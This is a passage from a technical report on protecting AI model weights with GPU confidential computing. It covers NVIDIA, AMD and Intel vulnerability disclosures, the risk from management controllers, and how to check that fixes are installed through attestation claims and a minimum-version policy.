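The effect of a toolkit flaw depends on where the toolkit runs. An attacker who uses one to escape from a container on the host gains control of a system that confidential mode already treats as hostile. If the container is inside the confidential virtual machine, the escaped program may be able to read the weights. Customers who run containers in their confidential virtual machines should treat a toolkit flaw like a guest-driver flaw and install the fix themselves.

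### What an intruder could do with a compromised controller

Suppose a company runs a secret model on one H100. An intruder breaks into the server's BMC through a flaw like the one in MegaRAC, then takes over the HMC through CVE-2024-0114. The table shows what could happen next, as inferred from NVIDIA's descriptions of the design.

| The intruder's action | Effect on the running model | What the company could find out |
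|---|---|---|
| Cut the power or reset the GPU | It stops, and the GPU loses its keys and data | The service has failed |
| Turn confidential mode off, or switch to the developer variant | None until a reset, which wipes the GPU | The next attestation should fail |
| Install altered firmware | None until a reset | The GPU should refuse to run it |
| Install old firmware signed by NVIDIA | None until a reset | Attestation should show the old version, but the company has to reject it |
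| Exploit an unknown bug in how the GPU handles management messages | Might expose the weights | Possibly nothing |

Old signed firmware is the most practical threat in the table. An intruder could install a VBIOS from before a security fix, which would still pass the signature check, then restart the GPU and exploit the unpatched flaw.

NVIDIA has a defence against this. Nertney writes that since the Ampere generation, an external chip has checked whether firmware is still valid or has been revoked, but he does not list the revoked versions. A customer can't assume that NVIDIA revokes every version with a known flaw, since doing so could also stop an operator from undoing a faulty update.

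The company can detect the old firmware before the GPU has the weights again, because the GPU can't switch firmware without a reset, and the reset erases the weights from its memory. The company is safe from a known flaw if it checks attestation after the reset and refuses the old version.

A virtual machine that checks the GPU's firmware only at startup might miss a later change. Its own memory may still hold a copy of the model weights after the GPU resets. If its software reconnects and marks the GPU as ready without a new check, it could send the weights to a GPU with vulnerable firmware. An unexpected GPU reset should therefore always trigger a new attestation.

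A bug in how the GPU handles management messages would be worse because the intruder might not need a reset, and attestation would not reveal the attack. No such bug is publicly known, but Gu and colleagues scanned only the registers that the host could read over PCIe, so their scan is not evidence about the separate management connection. Repeating it from a BMC would help test NVIDIA's claim that the H100 closes every path to customer data.

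### Systems with several GPUs

An intruder may gain more from controlling a management tool when several GPUs work together, because the tool can affect the links between them. With a single H100, the links shouldn't offer a way in. NVIDIA's slides describe a firewall that stops other GPUs on NVLink from reaching the protected region of memory. An intruder who connected another customer's GPU to the same links would still have to get past that firewall.

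**Protected PCIe mode on Hopper** is more exposed because eight GPUs exchange unencrypted data through NVSwitch chips. If an intruder with remote control of the baseboard could make an NVSwitch chip copy or redirect that traffic, they might not need to tap the connections physically. Nobody has publicly demonstrated this, and it would probably require a flaw in the NVSwitch firmware or its debug settings. The closest published case is CVE-2025-23302, the debug flaw in the LS10 switch.

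The minimum versions for this mode rule out some of the older flaws. In its release notes for the R580 driver, NVIDIA requires at least version 1.8.0 of the Hopper firmware package, which is newer than the versions affected by the HMC flaw CVE-2024-0114 or the VBIOS flaw CVE-2025-23301. The notes also list VBIOS numbers beginning with 96.00.D9.00 for package 1.8.0, so customers can match the package number in a bulletin to the VBIOS number in an attestation report. But a new VBIOS does not prove that the HMC is up to date, since an intruder could have changed one without the other.

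Blackwell encrypts the traffic between GPUs, so an intruder who controls the links should be able to interrupt the traffic but not read it. Customers need to confirm that the encryption is on, especially in systems that fill a whole rack. In a GB200 NVL72 rack, NICo can create NVLink partitions that determine which GPUs can communicate. If the traffic is unencrypted, a partition may be the main barrier between two customers' data.

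The NVLink switch trays in these racks also have software flaws. They run NVOS, which NVIDIA describes as a Linux-based operating system. In August 2026, NVIDIA fixed CVE-2026-24185, a high-severity flaw in how NVOS sets up the remote login program SSH, according to Security NEXT. An assessor who reads only the GPU driver bulletins would miss this flaw.

### Does it matter that these flaws are outside the trust boundary?

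A provider could argue that customers don't need to follow BMC bulletins. The threat model already assumes that the operator has full control of the management controllers, so even a flaw with a score of 10.0 gives an intruder only powers that confidential mode was meant to withstand. The record so far supports this argument, since no one has published a way to use any of the management flaws above to reach data on a GPU in confidential mode.

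But the argument assumes that the GPU's firmware has no flaw the intruder can exploit. Many firmware attacks are hard to start because they require privileged access to the server. A management flaw can give that access to a criminal group or an intelligence service, which has less reason than the operator to avoid such an attack. If the flaw is in a fleet tool, the intruder may also be able to search a whole site for the server with the oldest firmware.

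Management flaws therefore make an attack on confidential mode more likely, even though they don't break it. If a server has only a BMC or NICo flaw, the company usually needs only to ask the operator when it will install the fix, and to check attestation again after any unexpected reset. If the server also has an unpatched GPU firmware flaw that could leak data, the company should keep its weights off that server until the operator has updated the GPU firmware, because fixing only the BMC would not remove an intruder who was already inside.

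## What AMD, Intel and other accelerator makers disclose

Only NVIDIA's accelerators clearly offer outside customers a confidential mode today. An accelerator is any chip, GPU or not, built for the heavy arithmetic of AI. AMD and Intel sell CPUs that can connect a confidential virtual machine securely to an accelerator, but it is unclear whether any of their own accelerators support such a connection. Google and AWS, Amazon's cloud division, protect the chips they design in other ways, which require the customer to trust the operator.

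AI companies often use several kinds of chip. Anthropic, for example, trains and runs its models on Google's TPUs, AWS's Trainium chips and NVIDIA GPUs, according to Jang's *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*. Confidential mode on an NVIDIA machine does not protect a copy of the weights on another company's chip.

### Which accelerators have a confidential mode

| Accelerator | Protection outside the accelerator | Confidential mode on the accelerator |
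|---|---|---|
| AMD Instinct MI210 to MI355X | SEV-SNP, plus SEV-TIO for devices that support it | None established |
| AMD Instinct MI400 series | The same | Not established, though AMD has announced related features |
| Intel Gaudi and data-centre GPUs | TDX, plus TDX Connect for devices that support it | Not established |
| Google TPU | Isolation based on AMD hardware | Apparently none |
| AWS Trainium | AWS's Nitro System | None established |

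According to AMD, SEV-TIO, a feature of its server CPUs, lets a confidential virtual machine give a device direct access to its private memory after checking the device's identity and configuration. The device has to support the TDISP protocol, so an AMD server with SEV-TIO doesn't by itself give an AMD GPU a confidential mode. The technology is new, and AMD's *SEV-TIO Firmware Interface Specification* was still a "technical preview" in July 2025.

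Product names can add to the confusion. Google Cloud sells confidential G4 machines that use AMD's SEV, but the GPUs in them are NVIDIA's.

AMD launched the MI400 series in July 2026 with secure boot, encrypted links between GPUs and "hardware-based protection", according to StorageNewsletter's *AMD Launches AMD Instinct MI400 Series GPUs for Frontier AI, HPC* (2026). A confidential mode would need most of these features, and would also have to block the host's access and give customers an attestation report. A buyer should ask AMD whether the MI400 does both.

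Intel's equivalent of SEV-TIO is TDX Connect. Intel's *Confidential Computing* describes it as a secure channel to accelerators "from any vendor", but Intel also says the accelerator needs its own trusted execution environment, a protected area that the host cannot read. It is unclear whether Gaudi, Intel's own AI accelerator, has one. Intel has said that NVIDIA plans to support TDX Connect.

### AMD's GPU bulletins

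AMD discloses most of its GPU flaws in large batches. The table shows the ones most relevant to isolation, with CVSS 4.0 scores. Most of the fixes are in ROCm, AMD's software platform for GPUs.

| Flaw | Published | Component | Score | Fixed version and date | Time from fix to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-36312 | 12 August 2025 | JPEG hardware | 8.5 | ROCm 6.3, December 2024 | 8 months |
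| CVE-2023-31323 | 10 February 2026 | Secure processor | 8.4 | ROCm 6.2, August 2024 | 18 months |
| CVE-2024-36319 | 10 February 2026 | Video firmware | 6.3 | ROCm 6.2.4, November 2024 | 15 months |
| CVE-2024-36323 | 12 May 2026 | JPEG hardware | 8.8 | ROCm 6.3, December 2024 | 17 months |
| CVE-2023-31317 | 12 May 2026 | Secure processor | 8.8 | ROCm 7.0, September 2025 | 8 months |
| CVE-2024-21950 | 12 May 2026 | Remote management firmware | 1.8 | No fix planned | n/a |
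| CVE-2026-43598 | 6 October 2026 | RCCL, a communication library | 7.7 | ROCm 7.14, date not established | Not established |

The two JPEG flaws undermined isolation most directly. Instinct GPUs have circuits for processing images, and a customer's virtual machine could misuse the registers that control them. According to AMD, CVE-2024-36312 allowed a malicious virtual machine to read and write the memory of the host and other virtual machines (2025), and CVE-2024-36323 allowed one to access another virtual machine's data (2026).

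In both cases the attacker is another customer. On a GPU with no confidential mode, isolation between customers is the main protection, and these flaws broke it. So although an assessor can dismiss flaws in NVIDIA's vGPU manager, an AMD customer who shares a GPU can't dismiss these.

The secure processor is an on-chip controller that handles security functions. An attacker could use CVE-2023-31317 to read or write protected memory on the MI210 and MI250, and perhaps run code. CVE-2023-31323 is in the program that manages links between GPUs, according to AMD's February bulletin (2026). If AMD builds a confidential mode on the secure processor, similar flaws could undermine the whole mode, including attestation.

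AMD shipped video firmware with debug code still active, and an attacker could use that code to make the firmware read and write hardware registers.

**CVE-2026-43598**, a flaw in RCCL, is the one a cloud operator could most plausibly use. RCCL carries data between the GPUs working on one job. An attacker on a nearby network or on another machine in the job could send it a false memory address and perhaps run code. Because a cloud operator controls the network, this flaw could let it into a confidential virtual machine from outside. CIRCL's copy of the CVE record lists nine affected Instinct models.

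CVE-2024-21950 has no fix because AMD locked the affected boot firmware at the factory. AMD says the firmware holds no GPU data that could leak. If so, the flaw is harmless to model weights, but a system running the newest software can still have a known flaw.

A fix can also have several parts. AMD's *GPU Memory Leaks* lists a new host driver plus a firmware update, which AMD released in June 2025, 17 months after disclosing the flaw, as the fix for leaks between virtual machines on an MI210. AMD's mitigation for the wider problem includes a new mode that someone has to enable and that reduces speed somewhat. A customer would need to know that the mode is on and can't confirm this from a version number alone.

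### Intel's Gaudi flaws

The Gaudi record is thin, and neither of the two flaws below threatens the secrecy of the weights.

- **CVE-2025-27249** is in the Gaudi software. Dell (2025) rates its impact as medium and links to Intel's advisory, INTEL-SA-01374. The vector in Cybersecurity Help's *Denial of service in Intel Gaudi* (2025) shows that a local user could stop the service but not read or change data. The vector corresponds to a base score of 6.8. The fixed version and its date are not established.
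- **CVE-2026-27765** is in Intel's plugin for running vLLM, a program that serves language models, on Gaudi. It also allows only denial of service, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-27765* (2026). Intel published it on 11 August 2026 with a score of 6.8, and version 0.16.0 fixes it.

Neither flaw is in the chip's firmware. Two software crashes reveal almost nothing about how well Gaudi would resist a hostile operator.

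### Flaws in the encrypted PCIe link

In December 2025, vendors disclosed three flaws in IDE, the PCIe link encryption that SEV-TIO and TDX Connect rely on for direct access. According to AMD's *PCIe Specification Issues*, an attacker might replay or reorder encrypted packets without detection, or cause a reply to arrive in the wrong security context.

AMD scores each flaw at only 1.8. PCI-SIG, the industry group behind the standard, also calls them low-severity because an attacker needs physical or low-level access to the link. But the group warns that an adversary could "breach isolation between trusted execution environments" (The Hacker News, 2025). A cloud operator already has this access, so the low score should not reassure a customer.

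Sarvepalli (2025), writing for the CERT Coordination Center, lists AMD as affected by all three flaws and advises manufacturers to follow a correction to the PCIe 6.0 standard. For one of the flaws, CVE-2025-9614, Intel recommends following its own guidance and, as extra protection, using the first production release of TDX Connect, which it expected to come with version 2.1 of its TDX module. NVIDIA systems that still use bounce buffers should not be exposed, because they encrypt data before it reaches the link.

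### How disclosure practices compare

| Practice | NVIDIA | AMD | Intel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule | GPU driver bulletins on no fixed weekday | Mostly the second Tuesday of a month | The second Tuesday for the 2026 advisories cited here |
| Machine-readable formats | CSAF and CVE records | CVE records with fixed versions for each product; CSAF not established | Not established |
| Detail on firmware | Often does not name the processor | Usually names the component | Not established for Gaudi |
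| Attested version that contains the fix | Driver versions, but baseboard package numbers differ from the VBIOS numbers in attestation | Sometimes for CPUs, not in the GPU bulletins cited here | Not established for Gaudi |

AMD's GPU bulletins are better than NVIDIA's in some respects. They list fixes by GPU model, so the owner of an MI300X can ignore the entries for desktop cards. They also often credit whoever found a flaw, and in May 2026 AMD did so for all 21 flaws.

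The main weakness is the long wait between fix and disclosure. AMD fixed both JPEG flaws in ROCm 6.3 but disclosed the second nine months after the first. Delaying disclosure gives customers time to update before attackers learn of a flaw. But customers who don't know about the flaw have less reason to hurry, and an attacker may be able to find it by comparing the old and new software.

AMD's dates also need checking. The May bulletin gives 3 January 2024 for ROCm 6.3 on the MI210 but December 2024 on the MI300X, so the first is probably a mistake. AMD's *Linux GPU Driver NULL Pointer Dereference*, published in September 2026, lists July dates for a crash fix that AMD "plans to release", although those dates had already passed. Operators should confirm that the fixed driver is available.

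AMD's CPU bulletins are closer than its GPU bulletins to what a confidential computing customer needs. In its February 2026 bulletin on EPYC server CPUs, AMD (2026) names "a malicious hypervisor" as the attacker for some flaws. The three GPU bulletins in the table describe local users, privileged attackers and hostile guests, but never a malicious hypervisor.

For some CPU fixes, AMD has also told customers what to look for in attestation. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) lists a "Platform Info Bit" beside the fixed firmware for EPYC servers. But in September 2026, AMD (2026) removed "mitigation bits and TCB values" from another EPYC bulletin, so customers can't rely on bulletins to include this information.

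### Chips that only their maker operates

Google designs its TPUs, runs the machines that use them and installs the firmware, and AWS does the same for Trainium. Each company may be able to patch quickly because it doesn't have to wait for anyone else, but customers have to take its word that it has patched.

Google's Private AI Compute service runs Gemini models on users' private data. Google says an AMD-based environment isolates CPU and TPU workloads from the host, and a "hardened TPU platform" runs the language models. InfoQ (2025) reports that Google also extended its Titanium security hardware to TPUs. Jang, however, writes that TPUs do not yet support confidential computing. Both accounts could be right if the AMD hardware protects the CPU side and Google's own controls protect the TPU. Jang's claim comes from a personal post, so customers should check with Google.

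AWS makes the broader promise that, by design, its operators have no mechanism to reach data that customers send to an accelerator. This promise depends on the Nitro System, AWS's hardware and hypervisor. In 2025, AWS extended instance attestation to its GPU and AI accelerator machines, according to DEV Community's *Innovating with AWS Confidential Computing* (2025). AWS says this proves that only trusted software, drivers and boot processes are running on the instance. Its description does not mention the accelerator's firmware.

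AWS's design may protect a customer well against a dishonest AWS employee, but it is weaker against AWS itself because the company builds both the hypervisor that enforces the rule and the hardware that signs the report. In NVIDIA's confidential mode, the GPU's check at least depends on a company other than the operator.

If an accelerator's maker publishes no security bulletins for its firmware, an outside customer can still read the design documents and any independent audits, check the version of any driver in its own virtual machine, and verify the attestation. The customer can't find out whether the firmware had a serious flaw, when the maker fixed it, or whether the customer's model weights were on a vulnerable chip before the fix. An audit doesn't provide this information, since it covers the design at one point in time. A customer with valuable weights could ask for a contract that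 requires the maker to report such flaws privately, with the dates of the fixes.

### Why CVE counts do not rank vendors

CIRCL lists 997 vulnerabilities under AMD's name, but they include flaws in CPUs and programmable chips unrelated to AI accelerators. Even a GPU bulletin covers many products, and only eight of the 21 flaws in AMD's May 2026 bulletin affect the MI300X.

The number of published flaws also depends on how hard people look for them. AMD's own staff found 16 of those 21 flaws. A company that searched less would have published fewer and left its customers more exposed. Gaudi's short list could mean that its code is safe or that few people have examined it.

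Reporting rules also differ. AMD's *Security is a Priority* separates security bulletins, which cover new CVEs, from security briefs, which often have no CVE. In October 2025, AMD used a brief to report an attack on trusted execution environments through the memory bus. The attack adds nothing to AMD's CVE count, although it matters far more to confidential computing than most driver crashes.

Scores are also hard to compare because vendors use different versions of CVSS. AMD's video firmware flaw scores 8.8 under version 3.1, which NVIDIA's driver bulletins use, but 6.3 under version 4.0. CVE-2026-0481, a critical flaw in an AMD monitoring tool, scores 9.2 under version 4.0, although the only damage AMD lists is loss of availability.

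A fairer comparison would take one product from each vendor and count only the flaws that let an attacker cross the same boundary, such as the one between two customers. It would also measure how long each flaw stayed unfixed after someone reported it. The bulletins cited here do not give the reporting dates, so outsiders can't yet make that comparison.

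## How to confirm through attestation that a fix is installed

A customer can use attestation to check which firmware a rented GPU is running, without taking the operator's word for it. But NVIDIA's standard check only confirms that the firmware is genuine. A GPU running an old version with a known flaw can still pass, so the customer has to decide which versions are new enough and refuse the others.

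### From bulletin to verified fix

Suppose a company runs a secret model on one H100 and wants to confirm that the machine has the fix for CVE-2026-65152, the driver flaw from December 2026.

1. **NVIDIA releases a fixed driver.** For the R580 branch, this is 580.196.11.
2. **NVIDIA signs a reference manifest,** which lists the measurements that a GPU should report when it runs that version. NVIDIA creates a manifest whenever it builds a driver or VBIOS, and distributes them all from one server. Each manifest's name includes the version, so this one should be called NV_GPU_DRIVER_GH100_580.196.11.
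3. **The company rebuilds its virtual machine** with the new driver and records a hash of the image.
4. **The company's key server asks for evidence.** It sends a nonce, a random number that it uses only once. The GPU puts the nonce in its signed report, so nobody can pass off an old report as a new one.
5. **A verifier checks the evidence.** It reads the driver and VBIOS versions from the report, downloads the manifest for each, and compares the measurements. It also checks NVIDIA's signatures and asks NVIDIA's certificate-status service (OCSP) whether any of the certificates have been revoked.
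6. **The key server applies the company's own rules** and releases the key for the weights only if both versions are new enough.

NVIDIA's standard check ends at step 5. The verifier always uses the manifests for the versions that the GPU reports. If the H100 still runs driver 580.65.06 from August 2025, the verifier compares it with the manifest for that version, and the GPU passes.

The verifier can be NVIDIA's remote service or a program that the company runs itself. Running its own verifier gives the company more control, but NVIDIA's *Attestation using Local Verifier* shows that the program still gets manifests and certificate status from NVIDIA. Intel's attestation service, which covers both the CPU and the GPU, also depends on NVIDIA for this data. NVIDIA collects the IP addresses and unique GPU identities that its attestation service receives, which may matter to a company that wants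 to hide where its model runs.

A company that runs its own verifier should put it on the key server. If the verifier ran in the rented virtual machine, someone who had broken into that machine could falsely report that the check had succeeded. NVIDIA's *Command Reference* describes nvattest, a tool that can collect evidence on one machine and check it on another if the second machine knows the nonce.

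### What the GPU measures

The "driver version" in a GPU's report is mainly evidence about firmware. In the NVIDIA forum thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a user reports that the GPU still passed attestation after they changed the driver's kernel code and loaded it. According to a reply, the GPU measures the firmware that the driver loads onto it, and NVIDIA's attestation "does not check the kernel driver directly".

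The table shows where the evidence for each component comes from.

| Component | What measures it | Where a customer can see the fix |
|---|---|---|
| VBIOS | The GPU | VBIOS version in the GPU's report |
| GSP firmware and other code that the driver loads onto the GPU | The GPU | Driver version in the GPU's report |
| Fuses and hardware settings | The GPU | Result of the measurement comparison |
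| Guest driver's kernel code | The confidential virtual machine | Hash of the virtual machine's image |
| CUDA libraries and inference server | The confidential virtual machine | Hash of the virtual machine's image |
| Management controllers (BMC and HMC) | Neither | Only in the operator's records |

This matters for CVE-2026-65152 because the faulty permission check is probably in the kernel code. The kernel code and the GPU firmware normally ship together, so if the company built the image itself, the driver version is a good guide to whether the fix is installed, but it can't confirm this if someone has replaced the kernel code.

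To close this gap, the company has to extend the CPU's attestation to cover the driver. The CPU measures what is in the virtual machine's memory at launch, which may not include files that load from disk later. The user in the forum thread suggests the Linux features dm-verity, which checks each block of a disk against a known hash, and IMA, which can record a hash of each file as the system loads it. The key server can then refuse any image whose hash the company has not approved.

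Customers currently have to combine the CPU and GPU results themselves or use a service that does so. *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Xia and Yu, 2026) proposes a single result format for TDX virtual machines with NVIDIA GPUs on Microsoft's Azure cloud. The profile was still a draft in May 2026.

### Which fields to check

NVIDIA's attestation returns one overall result and a separate set of claims for each device. The overall result is only true or false, so a company that checks only that result will miss an old driver. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists the fields for each device. The field names below are from version 3.0 of the format, which both the local and remote verifiers support.

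| What to check | Field | Value to require |
|---|---|---|
| Driver version | `x-nvidia-gpu-driver-version` | At least the fixed version for its branch |
| VBIOS version | `x-nvidia-gpu-vbios-version` | At least the fixed version for that GPU model |
| Debug state | `dbgstat` | `disabled` |
| Secure boot | `secboot` | `true` |
| Measurements match the manifests | `measres` | `success` |
| Report is fresh | `x-nvidia-gpu-attestation-report-nonce-match` | `true` |
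| GPU's certificates | `x-nvidia-gpu-attestation-report-cert-chain` | Status `valid`, OCSP status `good` |
| Driver manifest's certificates | `x-nvidia-gpu-driver-rim-cert-chain` | Status `valid`, OCSP status `good` |
| VBIOS manifest's certificates | `x-nvidia-gpu-vbios-rim-cert-chain` | Status `valid`, OCSP status `good` |

A policy should also specify the format version, because the fields have changed. NVIDIA's older Python verifier uses version 2.0 by default, which reduces each set of certificate details to one true-or-false field. In version 1.0, the local verifier's claims show only whether the driver and VBIOS versions in the report match those on the system. They don't include the version numbers, so a policy can't use them to enforce a minimum version.

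The documentation can lag behind the products. *GPU Claims* describes the architecture check as accepting only Ampere or Hopper, although NVIDIA also supports confidential mode on Blackwell. A customer with a B200 should look at the claims a working machine returns before writing rules to check them.

### Does NVIDIA revoke vulnerable versions?

NVIDIA could make vulnerable versions fail its standard check by revoking the certificates of their manifests. According to NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide*, revocation means a driver or VBIOS "is no longer usable" and the user must switch to another version. The remote service returns error 5002 when it finds a revoked certificate.

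However, it is unclear whether NVIDIA has ever revoked a manifest's certificate because of a security flaw. None of the NVIDIA documents cited here promises to revoke vulnerable versions or lists revoked ones. An example on the wiki of the IETF, an internet standards body, shows NVIDIA's server still offering the manifest for driver 535.104.05, which is far older than the R535 fix of May 2026. The example doesn't settle the question, because the server could keep offering a manifest after NVIDIA revoked its certificate.

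Anyone could find out by downloading the manifests for several drivers with known flaws, such as 580.65.06, and checking their certificates with NVIDIA's status service. If all the certificates are "good", NVIDIA is leaving the decision to customers.

There is a reasonable case for leaving customers to reject unsafe versions themselves. Revoking a version would stop every customer who uses it from passing attestation, including those for whom the flaw is harmless. Many would have to wait for their cloud operator before they could update. But customers who assume that NVIDIA rejects unsafe versions may be relying on a protection that doesn't exist.

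Unlike an ordinary revocation, a "hold" generally suspends a certificate temporarily, but NVIDIA uses it to mark early-access software, according to its *Evidence Policy*. A hold therefore doesn't show that a version is vulnerable. The default policy rejects versions on hold, but customers can accept them. Production systems should normally keep the default, since early-access software may have had less testing.

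The certificate check also has to be recent. By default, the verifier sends a new nonce to the status service and expects the same nonce in the response. Customers can turn this off to cache responses for speed, but an attacker might then replay a "good" response from before NVIDIA revoked the certificate. NVIDIA recommends an encrypted connection in that case, which only partly reduces the risk.

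### Can someone go back to an old version?

The hardware may block a return to older VBIOS versions. NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* warns that customers who use confidential mode with Hopper firmware package 1.8.0 or later cannot return to 1.7.1 or earlier, because NVIDIA does not support it. Those older packages are the ones affected by CVE-2025-23301, the unsafe debug flaw.

"Not supported" could mean that the hardware refuses the old firmware, or only that NVIDIA won't help if something goes wrong. The external chip that checks for revoked firmware could block the old firmware, but NVIDIA does not say that it does. The company relying on a VBIOS update therefore can't assume that the update is permanent.

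Drivers don't appear to have a similar barrier, and NVIDIA's troubleshooting advice includes trying a different driver version. The operator can't change the driver inside an approved image without changing the image's hash. But if the operator kept a copy of the company's old virtual machine and the key server still accepted that image, the operator could start the old machine, let it receive the key, and exploit the unpatched driver.

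NVIDIA's *Appendix D. Lifecycle and Change Control* tells customers to "preserve rollback values" when they change a guest image, so that they can undo a faulty update. Customers should store those values safely but remove them from the key server's list of accepted images.

### How Intel and AMD report security versions

CPU makers have a more convenient system for this. Attestation reports from Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP include security version numbers for the CPU's security firmware and microcode. The vendor raises the relevant number when it makes a security fix that it wants customers to be able to require, so a verifier only has to check that the number is high enough.

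Intel also publishes data showing whether a set of version numbers is up to date and which security advisories apply to it. AMD normally derives the key that signs a report from the version numbers and a secret in the chip, so old firmware cannot sign as if it were the new version.

NVIDIA's GPU claims have no security version number and no list of applicable advisories, so the customer has to work out the minimum version from the bulletins for each driver branch and GPU model. In a check somewhat like AMD's, the firmware identifier in the GPU's certificate must match the one in the report, but the customer can't use this to tell whether the firmware has a known flaw.

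Version numbers of any kind can't confirm a fix if someone has stolen the processor's signing keys, because the thief could forge a report with whatever numbers the customer wants to see.

### Which combinations of driver and VBIOS work

The customer can't always install the newest driver, because it may need a newer VBIOS that only the operator can install. The August 2025 release notes for the R580 driver list these versions for confidential mode.

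| GPU | VBIOS version listed |
|---|---|
| H100, H200 | 96.00.D9.00.xx (package 1.8.0) |
| H20 | 96.00.D0.00.06 |
| H800 | 96.00.5E.00.02 |
| B200 | 97.00.C5.00.xx (package 1.2.0) |
| RTX PRO 6000 | 98.02.81.00.01 |

A supported version can still be vulnerable. For example, if the weakly sourced list of affected Blackwell versions is right, package 1.2.0 for the B200 still has the unsafe debug flaw.

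A driver may fail to start if the VBIOS is too old. According to NVIDIA's *Version 595.71.05(Linux)/596.36(Windows)*, this driver will not initialise on some Hopper GPUs whose VBIOS is older than 96.00.68.00.xx. Driver 595.71.05 fixed the May 2026 flaws in the R595 branch, so a customer with such a GPU can't get those fixes in that branch until the operator updates the VBIOS. NVIDIA's *Version 580.167.08(Linux)* has the same warning. If the H100s that Gu and colleagues tested are of the affected type, their VBIOS is too old.

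A user in the forum thread *GPU installed in this system is not supported* reports that driver 570.172.08 rejected an H100. The responder asks for the VBIOS version, so an outdated VBIOS is probably one of the first things to check for.

A firmware package can also fix one problem and introduce another. Package 1.6.0 fixed CVE-2024-0141, the VBIOS flaw that lets a tenant disable a GPU. But in Protected PCIe mode it could make GPUs disappear from the PCIe bus when the server started, so NVIDIA advised using 1.7.0. Package 1.7.0 has the unsafe debug flaw, so an operator who wants to avoid all three problems needs 1.8.0 or later.

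Attestation also requires NVIDIA to publish a manifest for the new version. If the remote service can't find one, it returns error 5009. NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* explains that this may happen because confidential mode doesn't support the installed version. A driver with a security fix may therefore work on ordinary servers before customers can use it in confidential mode.

The release notes also say that confidential mode does not support CUDA's forward compatibility, which lets programs built with a newer version of CUDA run on an older driver. A company that needs new CUDA features may also have to change its driver and perhaps ask for a new VBIOS.

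Server makers publish the pairs of driver and VBIOS versions they have tested. Hailu's *Implementing NVIDIA Confidential Computing on Lenovo ThinkSystem Servers* lists driver 570.172.08 with VBIOS 96.00.CF.00.02, and driver 580.105.08 with VBIOS 96.00.DA.00.11. The paper dates from March 2026, so neither driver has the fixes that NVIDIA released in May 2026. Customers who use only tested pairs get a more reliable system, but they may have to wait longer for security fixes.

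### A minimum-version policy

NVIDIA's *Configuring attestation* explains that customers can write their own rules for the verifier in Rego, a language for access policies. NVIDIA's sample policy in the *Command Reference* requires secure boot to be on and debugging to be off, but it doesn't check any version.

NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template*, which is for deploying confidential virtual machines, lists "NVIDIA driver 580+". This is the closest NVIDIA comes to publishing a minimum version. Driver 580.65.06 meets this requirement but has none of the 2026 fixes. It is unclear whether any confidential AI service publishes a stricter policy.

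The pseudocode below is for a company that runs its model on one H100 with an R580 driver. It requires driver 580.196.11, which fixes CVE-2026-65152, and a VBIOS from package 1.8.0 or later, which avoids CVE-2025-23301.

```
MIN_DRIVER = 580.196.11
MIN_VBIOS  = 96.00.D9.00.00

CERTIFICATES = [
    "x-nvidia-gpu-attestation-report-cert-chain",
    "x-nvidia-gpu-driver-rim-cert-chain",
    "x-nvidia-gpu-vbios-rim-cert-chain" ]

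decide(cpu_report, gpu_claims, nonce):

    # The virtual machine, including the driver's kernel code
    require cpu_report has a valid signature
    require cpu_report contains nonce
    require cpu_report security versions >= MIN_CPU_VERSIONS
    require image hash is in APPROVED_IMAGES

    # The GPU
    require gpu_claims lists exactly 1 GPU
    gpu = gpu_claims[0]

    require gpu["eat_nonce"] == nonce
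    require gpu["x-nvidia-gpu-attestation-report-nonce-match"] == true
    require gpu["measres"] == "success"
    require gpu["secboot"] == true
    require gpu["dbgstat"] == "disabled"

    for name in CERTIFICATES:
        require gpu[name]["x-nvidia-cert-status"] == "valid"
        require gpu[name]["x-nvidia-cert-ocsp-status"] == "good"
        require gpu[name]["x-nvidia-cert-ocsp-nonce-matches"] == true

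    # The fixes
    driver = decimal_parts(gpu["x-nvidia-gpu-driver-version"])
    vbios  = hexadecimal_parts(gpu["x-nvidia-gpu-vbios-version"])

    require first part of driver == 580
    require driver >= MIN_DRIVER
    require vbios begins with 96.00
    require vbios >= MIN_VBIOS

    release the key

If a requirement fails or a field is missing, refuse.
```

Some of these lines prevent mistakes that are easy to make:

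- **Comparing versions as text gives wrong answers.** In alphabetical order, driver 580.65.06 comes after 580.196.11, because 6 comes after 1. The program has to compare each part as a number.
- **VBIOS versions are hexadecimal.** In this system the letters A to F are digits, so DA is one higher than D9. Text comparison can fail here too if a tool prints lower-case letters, because computers usually sort "cf" after "D9". The vulnerable package 1.7.0 would then look newer than 1.8.0.
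- **Each driver branch needs its own minimum.** Driver 595.71.05 has a higher number than 580.196.11 but lacks the December fix, which came to the R595 branch in 595.112.13.
- **The number of GPUs matters.** NVIDIA's sample policy applies its rules to every device in the list. A rule of this kind is also true of an empty list.

The next table applies the version rules to real versions. All of these combinations might pass NVIDIA's standard check if NVIDIA supports them and has not revoked the manifests.

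| Driver | VBIOS | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 570.172.08 | 96.00.CF.00.02 | Refuse: wrong branch and old VBIOS |
| 580.65.06 | 96.00.D9.00.01 | Refuse: old driver |
| 580.105.08 | 96.00.DA.00.11 | Refuse: old driver |
| 595.71.05 | 96.00.DA.00.11 | Refuse: wrong branch, and lacks the December fix |
| 580.196.11 | 96.00.DA.00.11 | Accept, if the other checks pass |

Both Lenovo pairs fail. Before using the policy, the company should check that NVIDIA's compatibility matrix lists 580.196.11 with the operator's VBIOS, because otherwise the policy might reject every available machine. It should also raise the VBIOS minimum if any of the September 2026 firmware flaws turn out to need a board update.

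The company should test that the policy refuses what it is meant to refuse. A second template, NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* for confidential containers, lists several tests that should fail, including an altered guest image, a GPU with confidential mode off and expired certificate data. It does not list an outdated driver or VBIOS. The company could test the driver case by starting a test machine with driver 580.65.06 and a dummy key.

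### Exact versions or minimum versions?

A policy can accept only the exact versions that the company has tested, or any version at or above a minimum. Intel's policy tool for SGX, an older confidential computing technology, lets a policy either require a particular security version or set the lowest acceptable one, but not both.

Requiring exact versions keeps out new releases, which could have a new flaw or break the company's software, but someone has to update the list for every release. If the operator installs a new VBIOS without warning, the key server will refuse the updated machines even though they are safer than before. Requiring a minimum version avoids this problem but accepts future versions that nobody at the company has tested.

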